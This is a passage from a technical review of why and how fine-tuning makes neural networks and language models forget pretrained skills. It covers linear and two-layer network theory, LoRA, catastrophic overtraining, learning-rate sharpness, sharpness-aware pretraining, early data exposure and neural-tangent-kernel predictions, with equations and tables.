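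| Starting weights | Approximate penalty | What happens to pretrained features |
|---|---|---|
| $h$ near −1, small $\gamma$ | $\sum\lvert\beta_i\rvert$ | Ignored; training selects a few features afresh |
| $h$ near 1, small $c$ | $\sum\beta_i^2/\lvert\beta^S_i\rvert$ | Reused with little selection among them |
| Large $c$ or $\gamma$ | $\sum\beta_i^2$ | Ignored; training spreads over all features |
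| Small $c$ and $\gamma$, intermediate $h$ | Between the first two | Reused and refined |

The third row shows that pretraining can succeed and still leave nothing useful for the target task. Anguita and colleagues prove a limit that applies to the last row. If the penalty locally grows like $|\beta_i|^p$ and shrinks like $|\beta^S_i|^{-u}$, then $p - u$ is at least 1 and $p$ is at most 2. A network with the strongest possible preference for pretrained features ($u = 1$) therefore has $p = 2$ and no preference for using only a few of them.

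The best setting depends on the target task. In the paper's example, pretraining uses a tenth of all inputs. If the target task uses the same tenth, a lower $h$ worsens the results because it weakens reuse. If the target task uses only a tenth of the pretrained features, a lower $h$ helps training discard the others. A lower $h$ can also help when both tasks use the same inputs, if pretraining had too little data to learn its features accurately.

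Anguita and colleagues checked the direction of these effects on a standard image network, which they pretrained on 98 classes of small photographs and fine-tuned on the remaining two, with fifty random choices of classes. Smaller initial weights in the early layers improved the fine-tuned model, and larger weights throughout made it worse. A smaller output layer at the start of fine-tuning helped at intermediate numbers of examples. This last result is compatible with Kumar and colleagues' theory, although it seems to go against their advice. A smaller output layer makes the features change more, which in both theories is an advantage on new images of the same two classes, and Anguita and colleagues tested on such images. Their experiment did not control how many features the two tasks share, and the order of the early-layer scales was not always consistent, so it supports the general direction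 of the effects more than the four-way classification.

#### Keeping the pretrained prediction

Declèves and colleagues keep the pretrained prediction in place instead of resetting it to zero. When the two layers are almost equal in size, the leading part of the penalty becomes

$$\sum_{i\ \text{new}}|\beta_i| + \sum_{i\ \text{inherited}}\big(|\beta_i| - \text{sign}(\beta^S_i)\,\beta_i\big).$$

An inherited feature costs nothing as long as it keeps its sign, whatever its size, and reversing the sign costs $2|\beta_i|$. Suppose that $s$ of $d$ inputs matter for the target task, that pretraining missed $m$ of them or gave them the wrong sign, and that it also selected $f$ irrelevant ones. With noiseless Gaussian data, fine-tuning recovers the target weights exactly with high probability once the number of examples is at least a constant times

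$$s + f + m\log d,$$

plus a small term for the desired confidence. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $s = 100$, and leaving out the constant, this is about 1,020 without pretraining and about 150 if pretraining found 95 of the 100 inputs with the right signs. If it also selected 200 irrelevant inputs, the requirement rises to about 350.

When the answers are noisy, fitting the data completely would add irrelevant features, so the result requires early stopping. Declèves and colleagues prove that, in the limit of equal layers and with sufficiently strong signals, training finds all the missing features before it adds any new irrelevant ones. The number of examples their proof requires includes extra terms of order $m^2 + mf$, which they expect a sharper analysis to remove. Irrelevant features inherited from pretraining can remain because the penalty does not suppress them. A lasso penalty, which is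 proportional to the absolute size of each weight, can remove them if it is weaker for inherited features than for others but still above zero.

This kind of reuse offers little protection against forgetting. In linear regression, fine-tuning picks the solution closest to the pretrained weights. Here, when several solutions fit the target data, the leading penalty does not depend on the size of the inherited weights, and only a smaller correction term does. The network can therefore keep using a feature while losing the weight that the source task needed on it.

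Fully connected linear networks have no fixed list of features to inherit, but Anguita and colleagues cite Tahir and others for a similar conclusion, that transfer improves as the two tasks' features become more alike. Declèves and colleagues note that Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan have since extended the analysis to infinitely wide networks that learn features in both stages.

### Linear attention and learning from the prompt

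A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, an ability called in-context learning. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) analyses how fine-tuning can destroy this ability in a model with a single layer of linear attention. Attention lets a language model combine information from different positions in its text, and the linear version leaves out a normalizing function.

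The prompt contains $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ of one linear task, $y = \theta^\top x$ plus noise, followed by a new input $x$ whose answer is missing. Without the entries that play no part in the prediction, the model computes

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_i \big(a^\top x_i + b\,y_i\big)\big(g + x_i^\top Q\,x\big),$$

where the sum includes the new input itself, with its answer set to zero. The second bracket compares each example with the new input and determines how much it counts. Its parameters $g$ and $Q$ belong to the query-key matrix. The first bracket is what the model reads from the example, and $a$ and $b$ belong to the value matrix.

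Pretraining uses long prompts from many random tasks. With enough examples per prompt, pretraining ends at $a = 0$, $b = 1$, $g = 0$ and $Q = \Sigma^{-1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the inputs. The average of $y_i x_i$ approaches $\Sigma\theta$ as the prompt gets longer, so the prediction approaches $\theta^\top x$ for any task. Without examples, the model predicts zero. It also needs a fairly long prompt to predict well. When there is no noise and the inputs vary equally in all directions, a model given 1 to $d-2$ examples does worse than always predicting zero, where $d$ is the number of inputs.

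Now suppose a developer fine-tunes the model to do one task, $\theta_0$, without examples. The sum then has only one term, and the prediction is

$$\hat y = (a^\top x)(g + x^\top Q\,x).$$

If all parameters can change, the exact solution is $a = \theta_0$, $g = 1$ and $Q = 0$. With $Q = 0$, the model no longer compares the examples with the new input. Given a long prompt, it averages its first bracket over the examples, and the result goes to zero for any new input. In-context learning therefore fails completely, even for the task the model has just learned to do without examples.

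If the developer trains only the value matrix, $Q$ stays at $\Sigma^{-1}$. For Gaussian inputs, the number $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$ varies around $d$, so no choice of $a$ is perfect, but $a = \theta_0/(d+4)$ is best and leaves a small error. The parameter $b$ doesn't change, because a prompt without examples contains no answers for it to act on. With a long prompt from any task $\theta$, the prediction is now

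$$\Big(\theta + \frac{\theta_0}{d+4}\Big)^\top x,$$

which is nearly right.

The developer can also add a second loss for doing the target task with examples in the prompt. Training then lowers $b$ to $1 - 1/(d+4)$, which cancels the error exactly when $\theta = \theta_0$. For other tasks, the error in the weights becomes $(\theta_0 - \theta)/(d+4)$. Among tasks of the same size, this error is greatest for $\theta = -\theta_0$. Averaged over the pretraining tasks, the squared error is about twice what it was without the added loss. The table gives the remaining errors for ten inputs, excluding noise, as a share of the error from always predicting zero. The last two columns assume an unlimited number of examples.

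| Training | $\theta_0$, no examples | $\theta_0$, with examples | $-\theta_0$, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All parameters | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Value matrix | 14% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Value matrix, with added loss | 14% | 0% | 2% |

The added loss is a form of replay in the right format, but it covers only the target task and protects only that task. Replaying prompts from many tasks would be closer to the replay of source data in the previous section.

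Lee and colleagues report only qualitative agreement between these predictions and their experiments on synthetic and real data. The protection may also be weaker in a language model. In the linear model, the value matrix has separate entries for inputs and answers, and fine-tuning on prompts without examples can't change the entry that in-context learning depends on. A language model processes questions and answers with the same weights, so training its value matrices could disrupt how it processes both.

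### A solvable model of low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts fine-tuning to a small correction added to the frozen pretrained weights. *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model* (Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses this for one attention layer. Each input is a sequence of $T$ tokens, and each token is a list of $D$ numbers. Pretraining learns a full matrix from a number of sequences proportional to $D^2$. Fine-tuning adds a matrix $ww^\top$ and learns only the $D$ numbers in $w$, from a number of sequences proportional to $D$. The correct target rule is the source rule plus $w_*w_*^\top$. Source and target inputs have the same distribution, so this is pure model shift.

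Errors from pretraining act as additional noise in fine-tuning, because the frozen matrix gets part of each target answer wrong and $w$ cannot correct it. With linear attention and new target sequences, this noise is proportional to the source loss, so the best pretraining for the source task is also the best for the target task. This agrees with Hedges's result on penalties, since the target task here contains the whole source rule at its original strength. However, Duranthon and colleagues find that when fine-tuning reuses the pretraining sequences, a low target loss does not always coincide with an accurate estimate of $w_*$, because the pretrained matrix has memorized its training data.

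Their error formulas also determine the forgetting in the linear version. Let $\ell$ be the squared length of the learned $w$ relative to that of $w_*$, and let $o$ be the cosine of the angle between them. Then, in the limit of large $D$,

$$\text{forgetting} = \Big(1+\frac1T\Big)\ell^2, \qquad \text{target gain} = \Big(1+\frac1T\Big)\big(2o^2\ell - \ell^2\big).$$

If fine-tuning finds $w_*$ exactly, forgetting and the target gain both equal $1 + 1/T$. The gain and the loss were also equal in the house-price example with identical houses. If the estimate has a cosine of 0.8, the target gain is largest at $\ell = 0.64$, where both are 41% of their full values. A longer $w$ in the same direction would increase forgetting and reduce the target gain.

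The low rank therefore does not reduce forgetting caused by a real conflict between the tasks, at least when the conflict itself has low rank. It does help by giving fine-tuning only $D$ parameters with which to fit noise, compared with about $D^2$ for a full matrix. The pretrained matrix is also still there, so a developer can remove $ww^\top$ and recover the source model exactly, although this loses the whole target gain. While the correction is in use, forgetting can be substantial, as it was in Kalajdzievski's LoRA runs on Llama 2.

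## Whether longer pretraining makes forgetting worse

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, report cases in which pretraining a language model on more text makes it worse after fine-tuning, even though the pretrained model itself keeps improving. They call this catastrophic overtraining and explain it with a two-layer linear network.

The source loss after fine-tuning is the base model's source loss plus forgetting. Longer pretraining lowers the base loss, so it raises the source loss after fine-tuning only if forgetting rises by more than the base loss falls. Several experiments on this question measure only forgetting, but a rise in forgetting is not enough to show overtraining.

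### The effect in language models

The main example is OLMo-1B, a model with about one billion weights whose developers published checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from throughout pretraining. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned these checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with an assistant, and chose for each the learning rate that gave the best instruction following. The base model improved throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

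The effect varies with the task and the model. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the checkpoints to answer questions about images, performance on that task kept improving with longer pretraining, while scores on some text tests fell. OLMo-7B showed no harm from longer pretraining up to 3 trillion tokens, but this doesn't rule out the effect in larger models. The 1B model deteriorated beyond about 2,500 tokens per weight, and 3 trillion tokens is about 430 per weight for the 7B model. If this ratio determines when the effect appears, the 7B model would need over 17 trillion tokens to show it.

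The OLMo-1B checkpoints also come from a single run in which the learning rate kept falling, so the later ones differ in learning rate as well as in the amount of text. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise raised the loss more in models trained on more text, a pattern they call progressive sensitivity. With longer pretraining, the loss of the noisy models fell and then rose, and the rise began earlier when the noise was larger.

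Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. Tuning the rate for the target task helped only in some cases. In models with 30 million weights, longer pretraining eventually raised web-text loss after fine-tuning on four of six datasets, and it raised the target loss on two.

### Noise in a two-layer linear network

Plain linear regression cannot produce progressive sensitivity to noise. Adding independent noise with mean zero and variance $\gamma^2$ to each weight raises the expected source loss by $\tfrac12\gamma^2\,\text{tr}\,G$, where $\text{tr}\,G$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $G$. Since $G$ depends only on the data, this increase is the same at every checkpoint.

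Springer and colleagues therefore study a network $W_1W_2$ with two $d\times d$ layers. The inputs are independent with variance 1, and the correct source rule is a matrix $A_S$. The singular value decomposition of $A_S$ splits the rule into separate channels. Each channel takes one direction of the input, multiplies it by a strength $\sigma_i$ and sends it to one direction of the output. They call these strengths features and order them from largest to smallest. The loss is the sum of the squared entries of $W_1W_2 - A_S$, without the factor ½.

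Training starts from very small weights and learns the features one after another. Once the layers line up with the channels and are equal in size, the strength $s_i$ that the network has given to feature $i$ follows

$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = 4s_i(\sigma_i - s_i).$$

While $s_i$ is tiny, it grows like $e^{4\sigma_i t}$, so the time needed to learn a feature is roughly proportional to $1/\sigma_i$. A feature of strength 0.4 takes about 7.5 times as long to learn as one of strength 3.

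Suppose that pretraining has learned the first $n$ features completely and left the others at zero. Adding noise matrices $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ to the layers changes their product to

$$W_1W_2 + Z_1W_2 + W_1Z_2 + Z_1Z_2.$$

When one squares the error and averages over the noise, the products of different terms vanish. Each layer holds $\sqrt{\sigma_i}$ for every learned feature, so the expected loss is

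$$\sum_{i>n}\sigma_i^2 + 2d\gamma^2\sum_{i\le n}\sigma_i + d^3\gamma^4.$$

Learning feature $n$ removes $\sigma_n^2$ from the first sum and adds $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$ to the second, so it raises the noisy network's loss when $\sigma_n < 2d\gamma^2$.

For example, let $d = 10$ and $\gamma^2 = 0.05$, so that the threshold is 1. Five of the features have strengths 3, 2, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.4, and the other five have strength zero.

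| Features learned | Loss without noise | Added by noise | Loss with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.05 | 2.50 | 18.55 |
| 1 | 7.05 | 5.50 | 12.55 |
| 2 | 3.05 | 7.50 | 10.55 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 9.00 | 9.80 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 9.80 | 9.96 |
| 5 | 0 | 10.20 | 10.20 |

The noise does more damage with each feature learned, but overtraining begins only with the fourth. With a noise variance of 0.08, the threshold is 1.6 and the third feature already does harm. Springer and colleagues also saw an earlier turning point under larger noise. But with a variance of 0.01, the threshold is 0.2 and every feature helps. Overtraining is therefore inevitable in this model only if the noise is large enough compared with the weakest feature.

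### Fine-tuning the same network

For fine-tuning, Springer and colleagues assume that the target rule has the same channels as the source rule but different strengths $\tau_i$. A feature that pretraining has learned then moves from $\sigma_i$ to $\tau_i$. A feature still at zero stays there, because the gradient for each layer is multiplied by the other layer's weight, which is also zero. After complete fine-tuning, the source loss is

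$$\sum_{i\le n}(\tau_i-\sigma_i)^2 + \sum_{i>n}\sigma_i^2.$$

Forgetting is the first sum, and it can only grow as pretraining learns more features. The final source loss changes with feature $n$ by

$$(\tau_n-\sigma_n)^2 - \sigma_n^2 = \tau_n(\tau_n - 2\sigma_n),$$

so learning the feature hurts the source task exactly when its target value is more than twice its source value. The formal theorem assumes a factor of 4, which leaves room for approximation errors.

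Suppose the target task needs a strength of 1.2 for both of the weakest features in the example. Learning the feature of strength 0.8 during pretraining lowers the final source loss by 0.48, and learning the one of strength 0.4 raises it by 0.48. The second feature matters much less to the source task than to the target task, and fine-tuning cannot amplify it unless pretraining has learned it.

Overtraining in this account requires amplification. If the target task doesn't use a feature, $\tau_n = 0$ and fine-tuning erases the feature, returning the source loss to what it would have been if pretraining had never learned it. Longer pretraining then increases forgetting but doesn't make the final model worse.

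A penalty on the distance from the pretrained network raises the threshold. With penalty strength $\nu$, feature $n$ ends at $(\tau_n+\nu\sigma_n)/(1+\nu)$, and learning it hurts the source task only if

$$\tau_n > (2+\nu)\,\sigma_n.$$

With $\nu = 1$, the feature of strength 0.4 in the example no longer does net harm, but its contribution to the final target loss rises from 0 to 0.16.

The theory doesn't explain all the measurements. Without a penalty, the final target loss in this model is $\sum_{i>n}\tau_i^2$, which falls with every feature learned. Longer pretraining should therefore always help the target task, yet OLMo-1B got worse at following instructions and the small models got worse on two target datasets. Springer and colleagues' proof of overtraining covers only the source loss. Nobody has measured the strengths $\sigma_i$ and $\tau_i$ in a language model, so any agreement between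 theory and experiment so far is only in the direction of the effects.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The assumption that an unlearned feature stays at zero fails if the feature starts even slightly above zero, as it does after real pretraining. During fine-tuning, the feature then grows by the same equation as before, with $\tau_i$ in place of $\sigma_i$. If pretraining left a feature at $10^{-6}$ and its target value is 1.2, it reaches half that value at time 2.9. A feature that starts at 0.4 reaches 95% of the same target value by time 0.76. Fine-tuning about four times as long would therefore teach the network the missing feature, and starting at $10^{-12}$ would only double the time needed.

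Once fine-tuning has learned every feature, the short and long pretraining runs end at the same rule and the same source loss, so longer pretraining no longer makes forgetting worse. The theorem excludes this case by requiring initial weights that are exponentially small in the number of fine-tuning steps. It describes fine-tuning that is long enough to adjust existing features but too short to create new ones. This assumption is reasonable for a brief fine-tuning run but less convincing for one that continues until the model overfits.

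The assumption of shared singular vectors matters in the opposite direction. Without it, the learned features can rotate during fine-tuning, so one can no longer follow each of them separately. A network that has learned $n$ features has $n$ active hidden units. Suppose fine-tuning uses them to fit the $n$ strongest channels of the target rule, where channel $n$ has strength $\tau_n$, input direction $q_n$ and output direction $p_n$. Expanding the square shows that having the $n$th unit raises the final source loss when

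$$\tau_n > 2\,p_n^\top A_S\,q_n.$$

The right side is twice the strength with which the source rule connects the same two directions. If we assume the two rules share vectors in the same order, it equals $2\sigma_n$, as before. If the rules are unrelated, it is close to zero, and almost any additional unit does harm. Dropping that assumption therefore makes overtraining more likely, as long as inactive units stay inactive.

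### Learning-rate decay and sharpness

The linear theory treats pretraining as a continuous process with no learning rate. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that the learning rate is the main reason longer pretraining makes forgetting worse. They think that lowering it towards the end of pretraining, as developers usually do, leaves the model in a region where the loss is more sharply curved.

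The argument starts from sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If the curvature along any direction exceeds $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, each step overshoots further than the last and training is unstable. The data fix the curvature in linear regression, but in a neural network it changes with the weights. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that gradient descent on neural networks tends to increase the sharpness to about $2/\eta$, after which the sharpness hovers near that value, which doubles when the learning rate is halved.

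Computing the sharpness of a large model is impractical, so Rofin and colleagues estimated it by adding a small amount of noise to the weights and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. In a model with 14 million weights, this estimate followed the true sharpness closely. In five language models with public checkpoints, the estimate rose over pretraining. Two of these models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, were trained with a learning rate that stayed constant for most of pretraining and decayed rapidly at the end. Their estimated sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply during the decay.

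Forgetting followed the same pattern in SmolLM3. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned its checkpoints for 500 steps each, and forgetting at high fine-tuning learning rates jumped just when the pretraining learning rate began to fall. If the number of pretraining tokens alone caused this sensitivity, the sensitivity should also have risen during the long phase when the pretraining learning rate was constant.

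They do not claim to have proved causation, and their one direct test failed. They continued pretraining SmolLM3 for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with the rate decaying to zero over the second half. The estimated sharpness was similar in both runs and, if anything, fell slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that switching to a different pretraining dataset interfered with the test.

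The small-model results of Springer and colleagues may still be consistent with this explanation. They seem to contradict it because longer runs produced more sensitive models even though the learning rate fell to zero in every run. But the rate followed a cosine curve over the whole of pretraining, so longer runs also spent more steps at low rates.

In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues pretrained models of 60 million weights on 192 billion tokens each and varied only the length of the final learning-rate decay. The shortest decay tested, 5% of training, gave the least forgetting for a given target loss, although a decay of 20% gave the best base model. The schedule therefore affects forgetting even when the number of tokens is fixed, but the experiment doesn't rule out an additional effect of the number of tokens.

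The two explanations also refer to different kinds of curvature. In the two-layer network, the largest eigenvalue is $4\sigma_1$ once pretraining has learned the first feature. Later features don't change it, but they increase the sum of all the eigenvalues, $4d\sum_{i\le n}\sigma_i$, which rises from 120 to 308 in the example. Random noise raises the loss by $\tfrac12\gamma^2$ times this sum, plus the constant $d^3\gamma^4$. A noise test therefore measures total curvature, while the limit $2/\eta$ applies only to the largest eigenvalue. The two may rise together in language models, as they did in the model with 14 million weights, but the linear theory doesn't imply that they must.

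### Forgetting at the same fine-tuning loss

Rofin and colleagues also fine-tuned four models of about one billion weights on Anthropic-HH at a range of constant learning rates, and measured forgetting by accuracy on six multiple-choice tests. Among models that had reached the same training loss, those with higher learning rates had forgotten more, and their internal representations had rotated further from those of the base model. Because the comparison uses training loss, it does not show which rate best balances forgetting against performance on new target data.

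To find out why, they examined single steps early in fine-tuning. The rotation grows about in proportion to the step's length, but each further increase in length reduces the loss by less. A high learning rate therefore causes more rotation for the same reduction in loss. At a fixed learning rate, later checkpoints, which are sharper, behaved much like earlier ones at a higher rate.

This reasoning about single steps also applies to linear regression, but there the extra movement cancels out by the end of training. When an overparameterized model fits noiseless target data exactly, the projection formula given earlier determines the final weights. The formula doesn't contain $\eta$, so every stable learning rate leads to the same weights and the same forgetting. Small batches don't change this, because their gradients also lie in the span of the target inputs and vanish once the model fits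 every example.

Before convergence, the linear model can produce the effect if the learning rate is close to its stability limit. In the earlier example with unlimited target data, $\lambda = (1, 0.1)$, $\mu = (0.1, 1)$ and $\delta = (1,1)$, ten steps with $\eta = 1.9$ lower the target excess risk to 0.06 and cause forgetting of 0.41. Very small steps reach the same target risk with forgetting of 0.04. The large steps keep overshooting in the steep direction while they close most of the gap in the flat direction, on which the source task depends. If both runs continue to convergence, forgetting is 0.55 in each. Language models seldom fit their fine-tuning text exactly, so the comparison at equal loss does not by itself exclude a linear explanation.

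Rofin and colleagues ran a cleaner test on a diagonal linear network with 100 inputs. They gave it pretrained weights for a source task that used some of the inputs, then fine-tuned it on a target task that used a partly different set. The target task had fewer examples than the network had inputs. They trained almost to zero loss with both small and large steps. The network kept much of its weight on inputs that only the source task used when the steps were small, but lost a substantial part of that weight when they were large.

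The update rule shows how this can happen. Write one effective weight as $\beta = ab$, and let $g$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to $\beta$. A step changes $a$ by $-\eta g b$ and $b$ by $-\eta g a$. Suppose that one batch of data gives a gradient $g$ and the next gives $-g$. In linear regression the weight returns to where it started. In the diagonal network the two steps multiply it by

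$$(1-\eta^2g^2)^2.$$

For example, if $a = b = 1$ and $\eta g = 0.1$, both layers go to 0.9 and then to 0.99, so the effective weight falls to 0.98. About 35 such pairs of steps halve it. If the learning rate is ten times smaller and training takes ten times as many steps, the weight keeps 93% of its size. Fluctuating gradients therefore shrink pretrained weights that the target task doesn't need, and large steps shrink them more for the same progress on the target loss. Rofin and colleagues connect their result to a 2023 analysis by Even and others, in which large steps effectively shrink the initial weights.

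### Replications, conflicting results and remedies

Watts and colleagues observed progressive sensitivity again in models of 20 to 150 million weights pretrained on up to 192 billion tokens. Three of these researchers also worked on the original study, so this is not an independent replication. Rofin and colleagues, a separate group, found that later checkpoints forget more, which is stronger confirmation. However, their finding concerns the size of the drop from the base model and is clearest at high learning rates in fine-tuning.

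Other results conflict with this. Springer and colleagues cite a 2024 translation study by Isik and others in which longer pretraining did not make the fine-tuned models worse. They also cite Liu and others, who found that pretraining past convergence improved transfer, but reply that pretraining on web text rarely converges. In measurements by Wang, Tissue and colleagues, the effect on the source loss hardly depended on the pretraining checkpoint, which is also hard to reconcile with a general increase in sensitivity. The effect of longer pretraining therefore seems to depend on the model, the learning-rate schedule and the size of the change that fine-tuning makes.

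Several remedies for forgetting change pretraining. Watts and colleagues mainly test sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for weights that keep a low loss when changed slightly. At each step, the optimizer moves the weights a short distance in a direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient at that point, and uses it to update the original weights. In models with 60 million weights pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on computer code to the same target loss raised the pretraining loss by about 0.1 after SAM and 0.5 after ordinary training. SAM's advantage grew with the number of pretraining tokens.

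SAM often gave a slightly worse base model, so it might have reduced forgetting only by making pretraining less effective, as stopping early would. To test this, Watts and colleagues compared checkpoints with equal pretraining loss, and the SAM models still forgot less. A higher peak learning rate in ordinary pretraining also reduced forgetting, even where it made the base model worse.

SAM roughly doubles the computation in each step, but a short period of it may be enough to reduce forgetting. Watts and colleagues took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B with 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and trained it on 50 billion more with SAM. Compared with the standard recipe, this reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on mathematics by 31%. It also reduced the damage from rounding the weights to 4 bits by 40%. Because rounding involves no target task, this result supports the view that part of the sensitivity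 is a general property of the pretrained weights, as the noise model assumes.

Rofin and colleagues recommend the lowest fine-tuning rate that doesn't hurt the target task. They also cite work by Yano and others in which pretraining without learning-rate decay improved the models after fine-tuning.

### Early exposure to later training data

A developer can also change when the model first sees the data for a skill. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) study how much of a skill survives later fine-tuning. A developer first pretrains a model on web text, then teaches it the skill from a smaller dataset, a stage known as post-training. A user later fine-tunes the released model for some other purpose.

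In their main experiments, Feng and colleagues pretrained models with 135 million weights on about 10 billion tokens of web text, post-trained them to convergence on texts about music, and then trained them on texts about chemistry. They varied how much of the music data they also mixed into pretraining, from none to all of it, with at most one pass. When post-training ended, the loss on music was almost the same whatever the share. After the chemistry stage, it was lower for models that had seen more of the music data during pretraining, so the loss just after post-training didn't predict how well the models would retain what they had learned about music.

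The models with early exposure had also seen more music data in total, so in a second experiment every model saw each music example exactly once, either in pretraining or in post-training. Keeping all the music data for post-training gave the best music loss before the chemistry stage, but moving some of it into pretraining gave the best loss afterwards. Early exposure also improved the balance between the retained skill and the new task in three other dataset combinations, and models with one billion weights improved similarly. The small models improved further with replay, which added 1% web text to post-training, or with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Replay did less to preserve the skill at one billion weights.

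To explain this, Feng and colleagues extend the two-layer model of Springer and colleagues by adding specialized features that only the post-training data use. Without early exposure, these features are still zero after pretraining, and post-training cannot create them. Post-training can then reduce its loss only by changing features shared with other tasks, which later fine-tuning overwrites. With early exposure, the network learns the specialized features during pretraining, and later fine-tuning does not change them because its inputs never vary in those directions.

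Including a small amount of post-training data in pretraining can be enough for the network to learn a specialized feature early. If a share $\alpha$ of the pretraining examples comes from the post-training data and a specialized feature has strength $\beta$, the network learns it as fast as an ordinary feature of strength $\alpha\beta$. With a share of 1%, the network learns a specialized feature of strength 100 as early as an ordinary one of strength 1.

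The model fits the experiments less well than the general idea suggests. Under the model, a network that cannot learn the specialized features should do worse on the skill immediately after post-training, but the measured losses at that point were almost equal. The explanation also relies on the fragile assumption that features at zero stay there. If post-training ran long enough to learn the missing features from very small values, the final stage would not change them either, and early exposure would make no difference. In the experiments, post-training ran to convergence and early exposure still made a difference.

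Even within the model, early exposure need not reduce forgetting. If each feature evolves independently and every stage converges, the shared features change in the same way with or without early exposure, so the loss on the skill rises by the same amount. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that forgetting is at least as large without early exposure as with it. The model with early exposure would still end with a lower loss on the skill because it had learned more of it to begin with. Feng and colleagues did not vary the length of pretraining in their main experiments, so it remains unclear whether early exposure would offset catastrophic overtraining.

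## How well linear approximations predict forgetting in language models

In the two-layer networks of the previous section, forgetting comes from features that grow or shrink during fine-tuning. A linearized network keeps its features fixed, but it gives a formula for forgetting that a developer could evaluate before fine-tuning starts. The formula works only while the network's gradients stay close to their pretrained values.

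### How training on one input changes another

Write $J(x)$ for the row of derivatives of the pretrained network's output on input $x$ with respect to each weight. For a small weight change $\Delta\theta$, the first-order expansion given earlier is then

$$f(x) \approx f_0(x) + J(x)\,\Delta\theta.$$

Suppose the target data contain a single example $x_T$, on which the output exceeds the right answer by $e$. One step of gradient descent on the squared error changes the weights by $-\eta\,e\,J(x_T)^\top$. Putting this into the expansion gives the change in the output on any source input $x_S$:

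$$\Delta f(x_S) = -\eta\,e\,k(x_S,x_T), \qquad k(x_S,x_T) = J(x_S)\,J(x_T)^\top.$$

The function $k$ is the neural tangent kernel. It is zero if the two outputs depend on separate sets of weights, and large if raising one output takes nearly the same weight change as raising the other.

For a whole target set, let the matrix $K$ hold the kernel values between target examples, $k_S$ the values between $x_S$ and each target example, and $r_0$ the initial errors. Each step multiplies the errors by $I-\eta K$, and adding up the steps gives

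$$f_t(x_S) - f_0(x_S) = -k_S K^{-1}\big(I - (I-\eta K)^t\big)\,r_0.$$

Everything on the right-hand side is available before fine-tuning. If the pretrained network answers the source example correctly, forgetting on that example is half the square of this change.

For example, suppose the network is $v(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$ with all three weights at 1, and the target data require an output of 2 on the input $(1,0)$, where the network gives 1. The derivatives with respect to $(v, b_1, b_2)$ are $(1,1,0)$ on this input and $(1,0,1)$ on the input $(0,1)$. The kernel is 2 between the target input and itself and 1 between the two inputs, so in the linearized network, raising the target output by 1 raises the output on $(0,1)$ by 0.5. The true change is 0.41, as the earlier example of feature distortion showed. Plain linear regression predicts no change. The linearized network includes the effect of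 the shared layer but overestimates it by a fifth.

A language model has one output for every possible next token, so each kernel value becomes a matrix. The error becomes the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct token. The one-step formula still holds with these replacements, but the $t$-step formula does not.

In 2021, Doan and colleagues used this kernel to explain forgetting by the overlap between two tasks. Malladi and colleagues extended the kernel theory to fine-tuning language models in 2023. According to *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, they proved that fine-tuning with a meaningful prompt can follow the kernel under certain conditions, and that LoRA's kernel stays close to that of full fine-tuning. In some of their experiments, however, fine-tuning did not follow the kernel.

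### Keeping fine-tuning close to linear

*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* therefore enforces the linear regime with the penalty on distance from the pretrained weights. With penalty strength $\nu$, the weights after training time $t$ satisfy

$$\|\theta_t - \theta_0\| \le 2\ell\,\|r_0\|\,\frac{1-e^{-\nu t}}{\nu},$$

where $\ell$ limits how fast the outputs change with the weights. Without a penalty, this limit grows in proportion to $t$. With one, it never exceeds $2\ell\|r_0\|/\nu$. A further theorem limits the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned network and its linearization, but that limit keeps growing with training time. It is above zero even for a network that is already linear in its weights, so it says little about the actual size of the gap.

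The paper measures the gap in RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights, after fine-tuning with LoRA. The two tasks are judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and classifying the sentiment of a text (SST-2).

| Penalty | CoLA: weight change | CoLA: output gap | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: weight change | SST-2: output gap | SST-2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
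| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

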